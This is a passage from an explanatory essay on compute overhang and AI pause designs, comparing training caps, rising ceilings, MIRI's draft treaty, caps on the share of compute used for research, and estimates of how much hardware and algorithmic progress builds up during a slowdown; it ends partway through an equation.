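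This makes the hundredfold jump in the invented example less realistic. A developer willing to spend far more may still have to wait, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A quick jump after a cap ended would have to rely on chips the developer already has.

Frontier developers' compute ramp-up could end within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply between them at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

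To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion per year, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

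On these estimates, the ramp-up probably ends around 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first. People who expect transformative AI before then have little reason to hope that hurrying will slow takeoff. Those who expect it in the late 2030s have more reason to fear the jump after a cap, but less reason to want a cap now.

### Why smooth progress might not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone, reject the argument for speed more completely. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mainly object that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably care about what people want. Building smarter systems as early as possible doesn't solve that problem, even if each is only slightly smarter than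 the last.

They also doubt that scarce hardware would keep progress gradual. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence took many small steps but was still too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster successors run soon afterwards. They think there is plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. Chips freed at the end of training could also run many copies, as in the GPT-4 example.

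If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, J, the extra danger from a jump, is small because the steady path is already so dangerous. Suppose a steady climb ends in catastrophe 90% of the time and a jump 95% of the time. A pause that led to a solution would lower the risk by far more than the five percentage points that a jump adds. A short pause that solved nothing would gain very little, so their view supports a long halt but gives little support to a brief delay.

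Belrose, who thought developers could already align the models of 2023 pretty well, would reject the starting point. This part of the dispute is about how hard alignment is, so better estimates of the overhang wouldn't settle it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman's later behaviour showed that his argument was a hollow excuse. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made a similar criticism in early 2024, after news reports that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The reports came less than a year after Altman's essay.

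The $7 trillion plan was only reported, but OpenAI has since committed to a very large build-out. Fortune (2025) put its computing commitments at up to $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to CGTN (2026). In August it leased a ten-gigawatt campus, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

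This is good evidence that concern about overhang did not guide OpenAI's investments. It doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong, and people who don't sell chips, such as Belrose, also make that argument. Chips that companies immediately use for frontier models don't add to the overhang, though they would if a later pause left them idle.

But the build-out weakens the contrast between a pause and a gradual path with scarce chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If AI systems became able to do AI research in 2028 without any pause, developers would already have enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. Only the hardware that a pause would add to that stock counts against pausing.

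### If developers stop only the largest runs

The best reply in the comments on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* is that the post's conclusion depends on what sort of pause a government adopts. The commenter agrees that only hardware would improve much if a pause stopped AI research thoroughly, but considers such a pause unrealistic. They estimate that a rule against training the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, since companies would keep paying for chips and research.

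In the first section's invented example, developers could reach twelve times the original effective compute as soon as the rule ended if they had stopped only the largest runs, but only four times if they had also stopped research. The commenter adds that a narrow rule would give new companies a reason to invest, because they could learn what the leaders already knew and compete with them once the rule ended.

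The author replied to the critics that chip makers plan around expected demand, and that demand from the big AI companies would not keep growing smoothly through a long pause. This argument is more convincing for a ten-year pause than for a short one, because companies have already committed to much of the hardware they will receive over the next few years.

Another commenter worries that if governments start a pause only after AI has caused mass unemployment, the models of the time may be almost able to take over the world. Even a small improvement in algorithms could then make the pause untenable, no matter how long developers would need to use up the rest of the overhang.

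## The case that limits can cover chips and algorithms too

A rule that stops only the largest training runs leaves most of the overhang problem in place. Some people who favour slowing AI development, or want governments to be ready to slow it, conclude that such rules are too narrow. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, describes AI as the top layer of a stack of technologies whose lower layers keep improving when a government holds back a higher one.

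This suggests that regulators could either let developers use the stored improvements gradually or restrict chips and algorithms as well. In the first section's invented example, a two-year halt to frontier training left developers able to multiply their effective compute by twelve, with a factor of four from chips and three from methods. A rising ceiling would let developers use part of that twelvefold increase during the slowdown. Limits on chips and research would reduce the factors of four and three, respectively.

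### A ceiling that rises on a schedule

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) proposes that the largest permitted training run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58%, a year, which would double it every 18 months. At the time, training compute was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year.

The ceiling applies to something close to effective compute. If a major new method cuts the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of r, a model trained with it counts as having used r times its actual compute, so better methods use up the allowance. If the ceiling stays fixed, methods improve threefold a year, and all of the improvement counts, the number of operations a developer may use falls by two thirds every year. After five years, the largest legal run would use about 0.4% of the original number. Regulators would have to measure algorithmic progress well enough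 to justify those cuts, which is much harder than counting operations.

A rising ceiling still creates an overhang. In the invented example, effective compute under this schedule would grow 2.5-fold in two years, and developers could increase it almost fivefold once the rule ended. A fixed cap on operations would leave a slightly smaller overhang, a factor of four, but only because it would let effective compute triple. A small overhang therefore doesn't by itself show that a rule is well designed, since the easiest way to reduce the overhang is to slow development less.

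The ceiling would also take a long time to catch up with what developers could do. Epoch AI estimates that chips get 49% more cost-effective each year, so developers could use more compute each year even if their spending stopped growing. A ceiling rising by 58% a year would take about 37 years to close a tenfold gap, without counting better methods. felipecalerof points out that regulators could instead keep raising the ceiling until training runs reach some physical limit, such as the time it takes to move data between chips. The overhang would then disappear without a jump, but nobody knows when that would happen.

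The main argument for a rising ceiling is that it can add time when safety work is most useful. felipecalerof thinks this is a "critical window", when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can study them. A six-month pause that ends before the window adds no time to it, and may shorten it if catch-up growth carries developers through faster. A slowly rising ceiling that starts before the window and lasts until its end would lengthen it. Regulators also don't need to know exactly when the window opens, because they can adjust the rate as evidence comes in.

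Even so, felipecalerof wants to keep the overhang small, because a large one makes the ceiling harder to enforce. More organisations can afford to reach the forbidden level, a trend that Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Each organisation also has more to gain from exceeding the ceiling.

### Limits on chips and large clusters

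The most detailed plan for restricting chips and algorithms comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each would have a veto.

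The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models with more than 10^23 operations. A developer using between 10^22 and 10^24 must first hand over the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone may train with less than 10^22.

These limits are far below the frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. The low limit also means an overhang would exist as soon as it took effect.

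To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a banned model.

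Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. One clause addresses overhang directly by allowing the treaty's governing council to limit yearly chip production, so that countries could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build a stockpile that would help them race ahead after withdrawing. If production only replaced worn-out chips, the factor of four in the invented example would stay close to one.

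The clause allows such a limit without requiring it, and it leaves the existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the industry that makes them. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this option because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI and think inspectors can check how chips are used. This is a reasonable choice, but a government that threw out the inspectors would still have a large stock of chips ready to use.

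Finding the chips at large sites looks feasible. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, so enforcing the limit of 16 would rely heavily on sales records and informants. China's own chip industry also makes the task harder.

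Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference. Training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to running existing models. The draft treats that use as fairly safe, because in August 2025 its authors saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance AI research. That assumption is much weaker now that AI helps to build its successors, as Amodei noted. Inspectors might therefore have to check what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive.

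Some plans do not limit chip production. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause software progress while countries built up large amounts of compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises this combination.

### Limits on capability research

Chip limits do little to slow algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, regulators have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same models. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn, as Bostrom does, that the danger would eventually reach consumer computers, and they doubt that governments could monitor those or should try.

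Algorithmic progress can also come in bursts. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators who planned for a steady decline in compute needs would have little warning of another such discovery.

For these reasons the draft treaty also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. An international office would ban some of this research and let scientists pursue the rest under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

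Enforcement would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Developers would also be allowed to use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

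Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But AI knowledge is already widespread, with about 70,000 people attending the top conferences. The authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI undetected.

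The AI Futures Project suggests restricting the tools of research instead. Companies could use only AI systems that had finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. People could go on thinking and experimenting, but without help from the newest models. The rule would have more effect the faster AI was improving itself, and little effect if AI contributed little to research. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was being used for AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

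Chip limits may also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In one test of the model, time horizon rose with training compute in the same way in two families of language models that use different algorithms. This supports the assumption about how compute affects a finished language model, but it doesn't directly show how a shortage of compute would affect research.

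A commenter on the *Cruxes* essay by AI Impacts expected a chip shortage to speed up algorithmic progress instead, because developers who can't get more chips might work harder on efficiency, and some of their improvements would also work at large scale once chips were available again. The essay's author was sceptical, since developers have good reasons to look for better algorithms even when chips are plentiful.

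### A cap on the share of compute that goes to research

A cap on single training runs does not limit most research compute. felipecalerof estimates that final runs use about a tenth of the total, based mostly on one company in one year, and therefore recommends a limit on each company's total research compute, with a tax that rises steeply just below it. The post keeps a cap on training runs as a backstop, because a company might pass off many small experiments as customer service but would find it harder to disguise one enormous run.

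Larsen and Dean have worked out how companies could report such figures. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the totals before publication. The table shows their example of a company before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

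| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The figures are rounded, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The company could sell much more of its chips' output. That makes the plan easier to accept than a ban on training, although customers might not want that much more at the current price.

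Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the capability share starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. They are not very confident in any particular detail, and published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

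### Why the share has to keep shrinking

A weakness of capping the share is that the total keeps growing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) derives a formula for how much this growth matters.

Let a developer's total compute at time t be K(t) = K0·exp(Gt), where K0 is the starting amount and G is the growth rate. The developer normally uses a share x0 of this compute for capability research. After u months of normal development, its research compute is x0·K0·exp(Gu).

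Now suppose the developer does no capability research for the first τ months and then begins. When it is u months into its delayed programme, its total compute is K0·exp(G(τ + u)). That is exp(Gτ) times what it would have had at the same stage without the delay. To have the same research compute as before, it needs only the share

x = x0·exp(−Gτ)

Gan calls this the replay identity. In the model, the speed of research depends only on research compute and on how capable the developer's best model is. A developer that uses the smaller share therefore repeats its old path exactly and reaches every milestone τ months late.

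If compute quadruples every year, a developer that used half its compute for research needs only an eighth of it for the same research after waiting one year, and 1/32 after two years. The rest is free for serving customers or for safety research, and Gan uses the model to estimate how much danger the safety research could remove.

The identity also shows how catch-up growth happens. If the developer waits a year and then returns to spending half its compute on research, it has four times as much research compute at each stage as it would have had without the wait. In Gan's main scenario, that doubles the speed of research. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. After the wait, it would take about 11 months. Catch-up growth would therefore cancel nearly seven months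 of the twelve-month wait, leaving a delay of about five months.

A fixed cap allows something similar. Suppose a company cuts its research share from 64% to 15% and holds it there while its total compute quadruples every year. After about 12.6 months, 15% of its compute is as much as 64% was at the start. Its research compute still quadruples every year after the cut, but with that lag. In Gan's model, such a cut delays a milestone by at most 12.6 months, however long the cap lasts. This is close to Larsen and Dean's separate estimate of a year, though the match may be partly luck.

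To slow research for longer, regulators would have to lower the share every year. If they wanted research compute to double each year while total compute quadrupled, they would have to halve the share annually, from 15% to 7.5% and then to 3.75%. A company would probably resist the later cuts more than the first, since by then it would have few research projects left to drop and foreign rivals might be closer to catching up.

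The AI Futures Project sees a related problem with fixed shares of compute. Its example of a domestic rule reserves at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group finds that most of the delay from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. It would prefer to limit the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. But it admits that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could abuse their judgements more easily than a numerical rule.

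Even a shrinking share works only if research elsewhere also slows down, because the replay identity leaves out discoveries made outside the company. If other researchers published methods during the one-year wait that made research compute three times as productive, the company would have to cut its share to about 4%, a third of an eighth, to avoid catching up. The formula also assumes that the rule stays in force.

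### Watching research in other countries

All four designs need some control over algorithms, at least if they are to last. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports restraint but considers such control one of the biggest uncertainties about it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Carlsmith calculates that if a leading developer paused, a secret project with a tenth of its compute that kept improving its algorithms at that rate would catch up in just over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about four and a half years.

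A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would work on it and they would have less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. The calculation also assumes that the secret project starts with algorithms as good as the leader's, which better security at the leading companies would make less likely.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country, because governments already prohibit some kinds of weapons research and most researchers obey the law. Checking a rival country is much harder. American officials might be confident that China had built no new data centres and still not know whether a small team was improving algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. To be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden AI research,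 governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than chip monitoring.

Undetected research could also weaken the limits on chips. If each country assumes the other is improving its algorithms in secret, each has a reason to do the same, even if both would prefer to stop. Carlsmith thinks this would make countries trust each other less, and perhaps lead them to leave the agreement early or never sign it.

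Carlsmith still expects that a large group of countries could use compute limits to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, especially if they tightened the limits as algorithms improved. Pauses lasting decades look much more doubtful. His view partly answers the overhang objection, because the early years of a pause are probably also the most valuable for safety research. But it gives less support to MIRI's plan, which may need to last for decades.

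### Telling safety research from capability research

Any limit on capability research has to define what counts. Larsen and Dean count all compute that makes AI even slightly more capable, including when it also makes AI safer. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. A definition this broad is hard to evade, but under it a strict cap would also restrict some of the safety research that the slowdown is meant to make time for.

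Publication could make the distinction between safety and capability research less important. The AI Futures Project would let companies use the compute allocated to safety freely as long as they published the results and most of the code. A company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Companies could also openly spend 5% of compute on capabilities. In estimating the rule's effect, the group assumes that safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%.

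If companies have to publish the code from their safety experiments, they may avoid using their real algorithms, which would make the results less useful. Publication also makes any discovery that improves capabilities available to everyone, including developers in countries without a cap. The group suggests starting with a safety requirement of about 5% and raising it only if the research turns out to help safety more than capabilities.

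A complete halt avoids much of this difficulty but raises the question of how to use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make people more intelligent so that they could solve the problem later. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human biology, and would rather let researchers and AI systems keep working on alignment. That means allowing some AI development once it looks safe enough. A national regulator could review a company's evidence in confidence, but reviewers in an international body might pass the company's algorithms to a rival government, where any secret project would benefit from them.

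### What broader limits cost

Restricting more inputs lets less overhang build up, but it also affects more people. felipecalerof thinks direct limits on chip factories or academic research would have very large downsides and would rather restrict research compute inside AI companies. MIRI's authors accept large downsides because they think the alternative may be human extinction. They acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign it.

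A narrower agreement would be easier to reach, but the delay would be shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, roughly half the time the AI Futures Project expects. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Carlsmith worries most that worldwide restraint would concentrate power. An organisation strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that strength, and countries might merge their AI projects to make them easier to control. Restraint could also erase democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. But unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too, so Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a decisive objection.

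Even under perfect restraint, people would die while waiting for safe, advanced AI, as Bostrom stresses. Carlsmith puts those deaths at about 0.75% of people a year, and the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size is quite easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

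The breadth of an agreement affects both J, the extra danger from a jump, and p, the chance that the jump happens. Limits on chips and research reduce J because developers have fewer unused chips and algorithmic advances to exploit if the agreement ends. They may also raise p, since each added restriction gives governments another reason to leave and to suspect each other of cheating. Broad limits improve on a simple training cap only if the reduction in J outweighs any increase in p. For algorithms, that depends heavily on how much secret research inspectors can detect.

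## How much hardware and algorithmic progress piles up during a slowdown

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that after a three-year pause on the largest training runs, developers could train with about 32,000 times as much effective compute as before. J, the extra danger from a jump that large, would be hard to dismiss.

### The 32,000-fold calculation

The figure is the product of three factors. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good at running AI models as the card before it. The commenter expected three more generations during the pause, each with the same gain, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much computation. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64 for them. Spending on the largest run would double each year, for a factor of 8. The product is 32,768.

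The hardware factor is much too high. Nvidia's AI chips have advanced about one generation every two years, so three generations don't fit into three years. The H100 dominated sales of AI chips in 2023, and its successor, the GB200, first sold in quantity in late 2024. The next generation, Rubin, had no recorded sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Newer chips also cost more. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is a gain of 49% a year over nine years, the same rate Epoch AI measures for all AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 3.3 in three years, or between 2.5 and 4.6 given the uncertainty in the estimate. The gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar hardly rose between early 2023 and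 mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as the new generation took over, so how much hardware progress accumulates during a one-year pause depends a lot on when the pause starts.

The table compares the commenter's factors with recent trends. The spending factor is below the recent trend, since the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. The algorithmic factor implies a fourfold gain each year, which is within the range of published estimates.

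| Factor | Commenter, three years | Recent yearly trend | Trend over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 64 | 1.49 | 3.3 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 3.5 | 43 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 64 | 3 to 10 | 27 to 1,000 |
| Product | 32,768 | 16 to 52 | 3,800 to 142,000 |

So the commenter's total is a plausible estimate of three years of ordinary progress, partly because the errors in the hardware and spending figures offset each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the same kinds of growth and gets about tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years, which it calls conservative.

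Growth in the installed stock of chips is a better measure of hardware buildup during a pause than ordinary progress, because it counts what companies actually buy. Money that a developer doesn't spend during a pause doesn't turn into chips, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build once the developer decides to spend it. Growth in the installed stock also already includes both higher spending and better performance per dollar.

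Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will be about 17 times as large after three years. OpenAI's own compute has grown faster, roughly quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 64. This matches the commenter's hardware figure but already includes growth in spending, so multiplying by a further 8 would count that growth twice.

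### Which estimate of algorithmic progress to use

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ so much that the choice among them affects the calculation more than any other input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several measurements, including one based on the falling price of running open models, and estimates about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests of AI on one scale, has a central estimate of about tenfold by its most direct method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also estimates tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a total gain of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold.

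Most researchers get these figures by finding models that reach the same test score with less and less training compute. There are few such models, and developers often keep the compute secret. Statistical estimates that use more of the data have to assume, for example, that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

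The highest figures also measure something slightly different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, is one way to do that with less compute. But as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let anyone go beyond the best existing model with the same compute. The overhang depends on going beyond that model, so the catch-up figures are probably too high for estimating it. They are more relevant to how many other developers could reach the old frontier during a pause.

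*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports treating hardware and algorithmic progress separately. Over the period it covers, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, but improvements shared across the industry accounted for a factor of only 7.5. At the frontier, most progress came from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it misses an important recent source of progress.

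Threefold a year seems a reasonable middle assumption for the frontier, and tenfold a reasonable high one.

### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The essay's author expected a pause to reduce demand for chips. The size of the reduction would depend first on what share of that demand comes from the work the pause stops.

A cap on training runs would stop very little hardware and algorithmic progress, because final training runs appear to use a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and serving customers used the other half. The five largest frontier developers together use less than half of the world's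 AI compute. If OpenAI's split between research and serving customers is typical of the five, their final training runs use between 2% and 6% of the world's supply, and a cap would affect only the largest of those runs.

A full research pause would free up to a quarter of the compute supply, or nearly a third if companies spend 64% of their compute on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. The shock to the market would be less severe than it sounds, because the stock of compute triples every year and the freed share equals only three or four months of growth.

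Customers would probably take much of the freed capacity at first. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to Anthropic and OpenAI buying as much compute as they could. Much of the remaining demand has little to do with frontier language models. Meta, for instance, uses large numbers of chips to choose what people see on Instagram.

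Over a longer pause, hardware growth depends more on investors' expectations than on current demand. Companies are building data centres partly because they expect much better models, and they can't pay for all of the construction out of income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders might well become more cautious if they stopped expecting better models.

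The stock of computing power would keep growing even if investment fell sharply, though. Suppose the stock tripled over the past year, so two thirds of it is less than a year old, and each dollar buys 49% more performance every year. The table shows how large the stock would become if no chips wore out.

| Yearly spending on chips | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half and stays there | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
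| Stays flat | 2.0 times | 5.7 times |
| Rises enough for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year | 2.7 times | 17 times |

The essay is therefore right that lower demand would reduce the overhang, and over three years the reduction could be large. But only a collapse in spending would prevent an overhang entirely. A fall in investment would have less effect during a one-year pause, since much of that year's hardware would already be on order.

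Governments may not want chip investment to fall either. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can tolerate slower research because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. A government that accepted this argument would slow research while encouraging companies to keep building compute, and that combination stores up the most hardware.

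Growth in the stock also affects how long a pause can last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that starts six months behind a leader who has stopped. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the leader does. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but after two years it would need less than six. If investment fell, that time would shrink more slowly.

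### Ageing chips and chips that serve customers

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips probably last between three and six years. If the stock has been tripling every year, only about 11% of it is more than two years old, so few chips would wear out during a one-year pause even if they lasted only three years. Over a three-year pause, that lifespan would remove every chip that was running at the start. With flat spending, the stock would still grow 4.7-fold, compared with 5.7-fold if nothing wore out, because chips added during the pause would make up most of it.

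Chip ageing matters more if governments also stop chip production. With no new chips, the stock would shrink by only about 4% in three years if chips last six years, but nothing would be left if they last three. A treaty that allows replacements, as MIRI's draft does, keeps the stock roughly level in either case.

Companies could use many of their customer-serving chips for training. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it keeps access to them for years. Some data centres lack the fast connections that large training runs need, but this matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Most of the computation goes into these attempts. Larsen and Dean count them as inference in their accounting system, and chips that serve customers are well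 suited to them.

Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than engineering to moving computing capacity back to research. A company that had spent three years selling nearly all its capacity would lose revenue if it took back a large share, but it would probably do so anyway if its competitors did.

The same chips can also run more AI agents over time, because engineers keep making inference more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If both rates lasted three years, agent capacity would grow 97-fold and compute 18-fold. A calculation based on training compute alone therefore understates how many AI agents developers could assign to research after a pause. A rule that exempts customer service would do little to prevent this growth in capacity.

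### How a slowdown affects algorithmic progress

A cap on training runs would leave most algorithmic research possible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs. Nine used negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

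Barnett counted only the experiments in the original publications, so the estimates leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The compute needed to develop a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the median could reach 10^24 operations by 2028, which is the limit on a single run in MIRI's draft treaty. Under a cap, however, researchers would work more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Some of the most important ideas have needed little. The transformer, for example, took only about 4 × 10^19 operations and a single machine with eight chips.

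A new method may be worth less if developers can't use it in a large run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In small runs of 10^15 operations, the modern design needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed about a twenty-sixth. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though that is far beyond the scale of the experiments. Two changes account for most of the gain, and both help more in larger runs: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

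If this pattern holds for new methods, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing. Progress under a cap would then be slower than the usual estimates. But some methods discovered during the cap would show their full value only after it ended, and those gains are part of the overhang. Some of these methods would disappoint, because nobody would have tested them at scale, and researchers at frontier companies find that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

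Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Companies could use better data immediately under a cap, which would raise capability during the slowdown and make the increase afterwards smaller.

Chip limits would slow algorithmic research more than a training cap would, because they restrict the compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard economic model of research, in which algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

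dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research. When E grows at a constant rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If E suddenly stops growing, progress doesn't stop, but it slows down year by year. From that moment,

A(t) = (1 + λgt)^(a/(λg))

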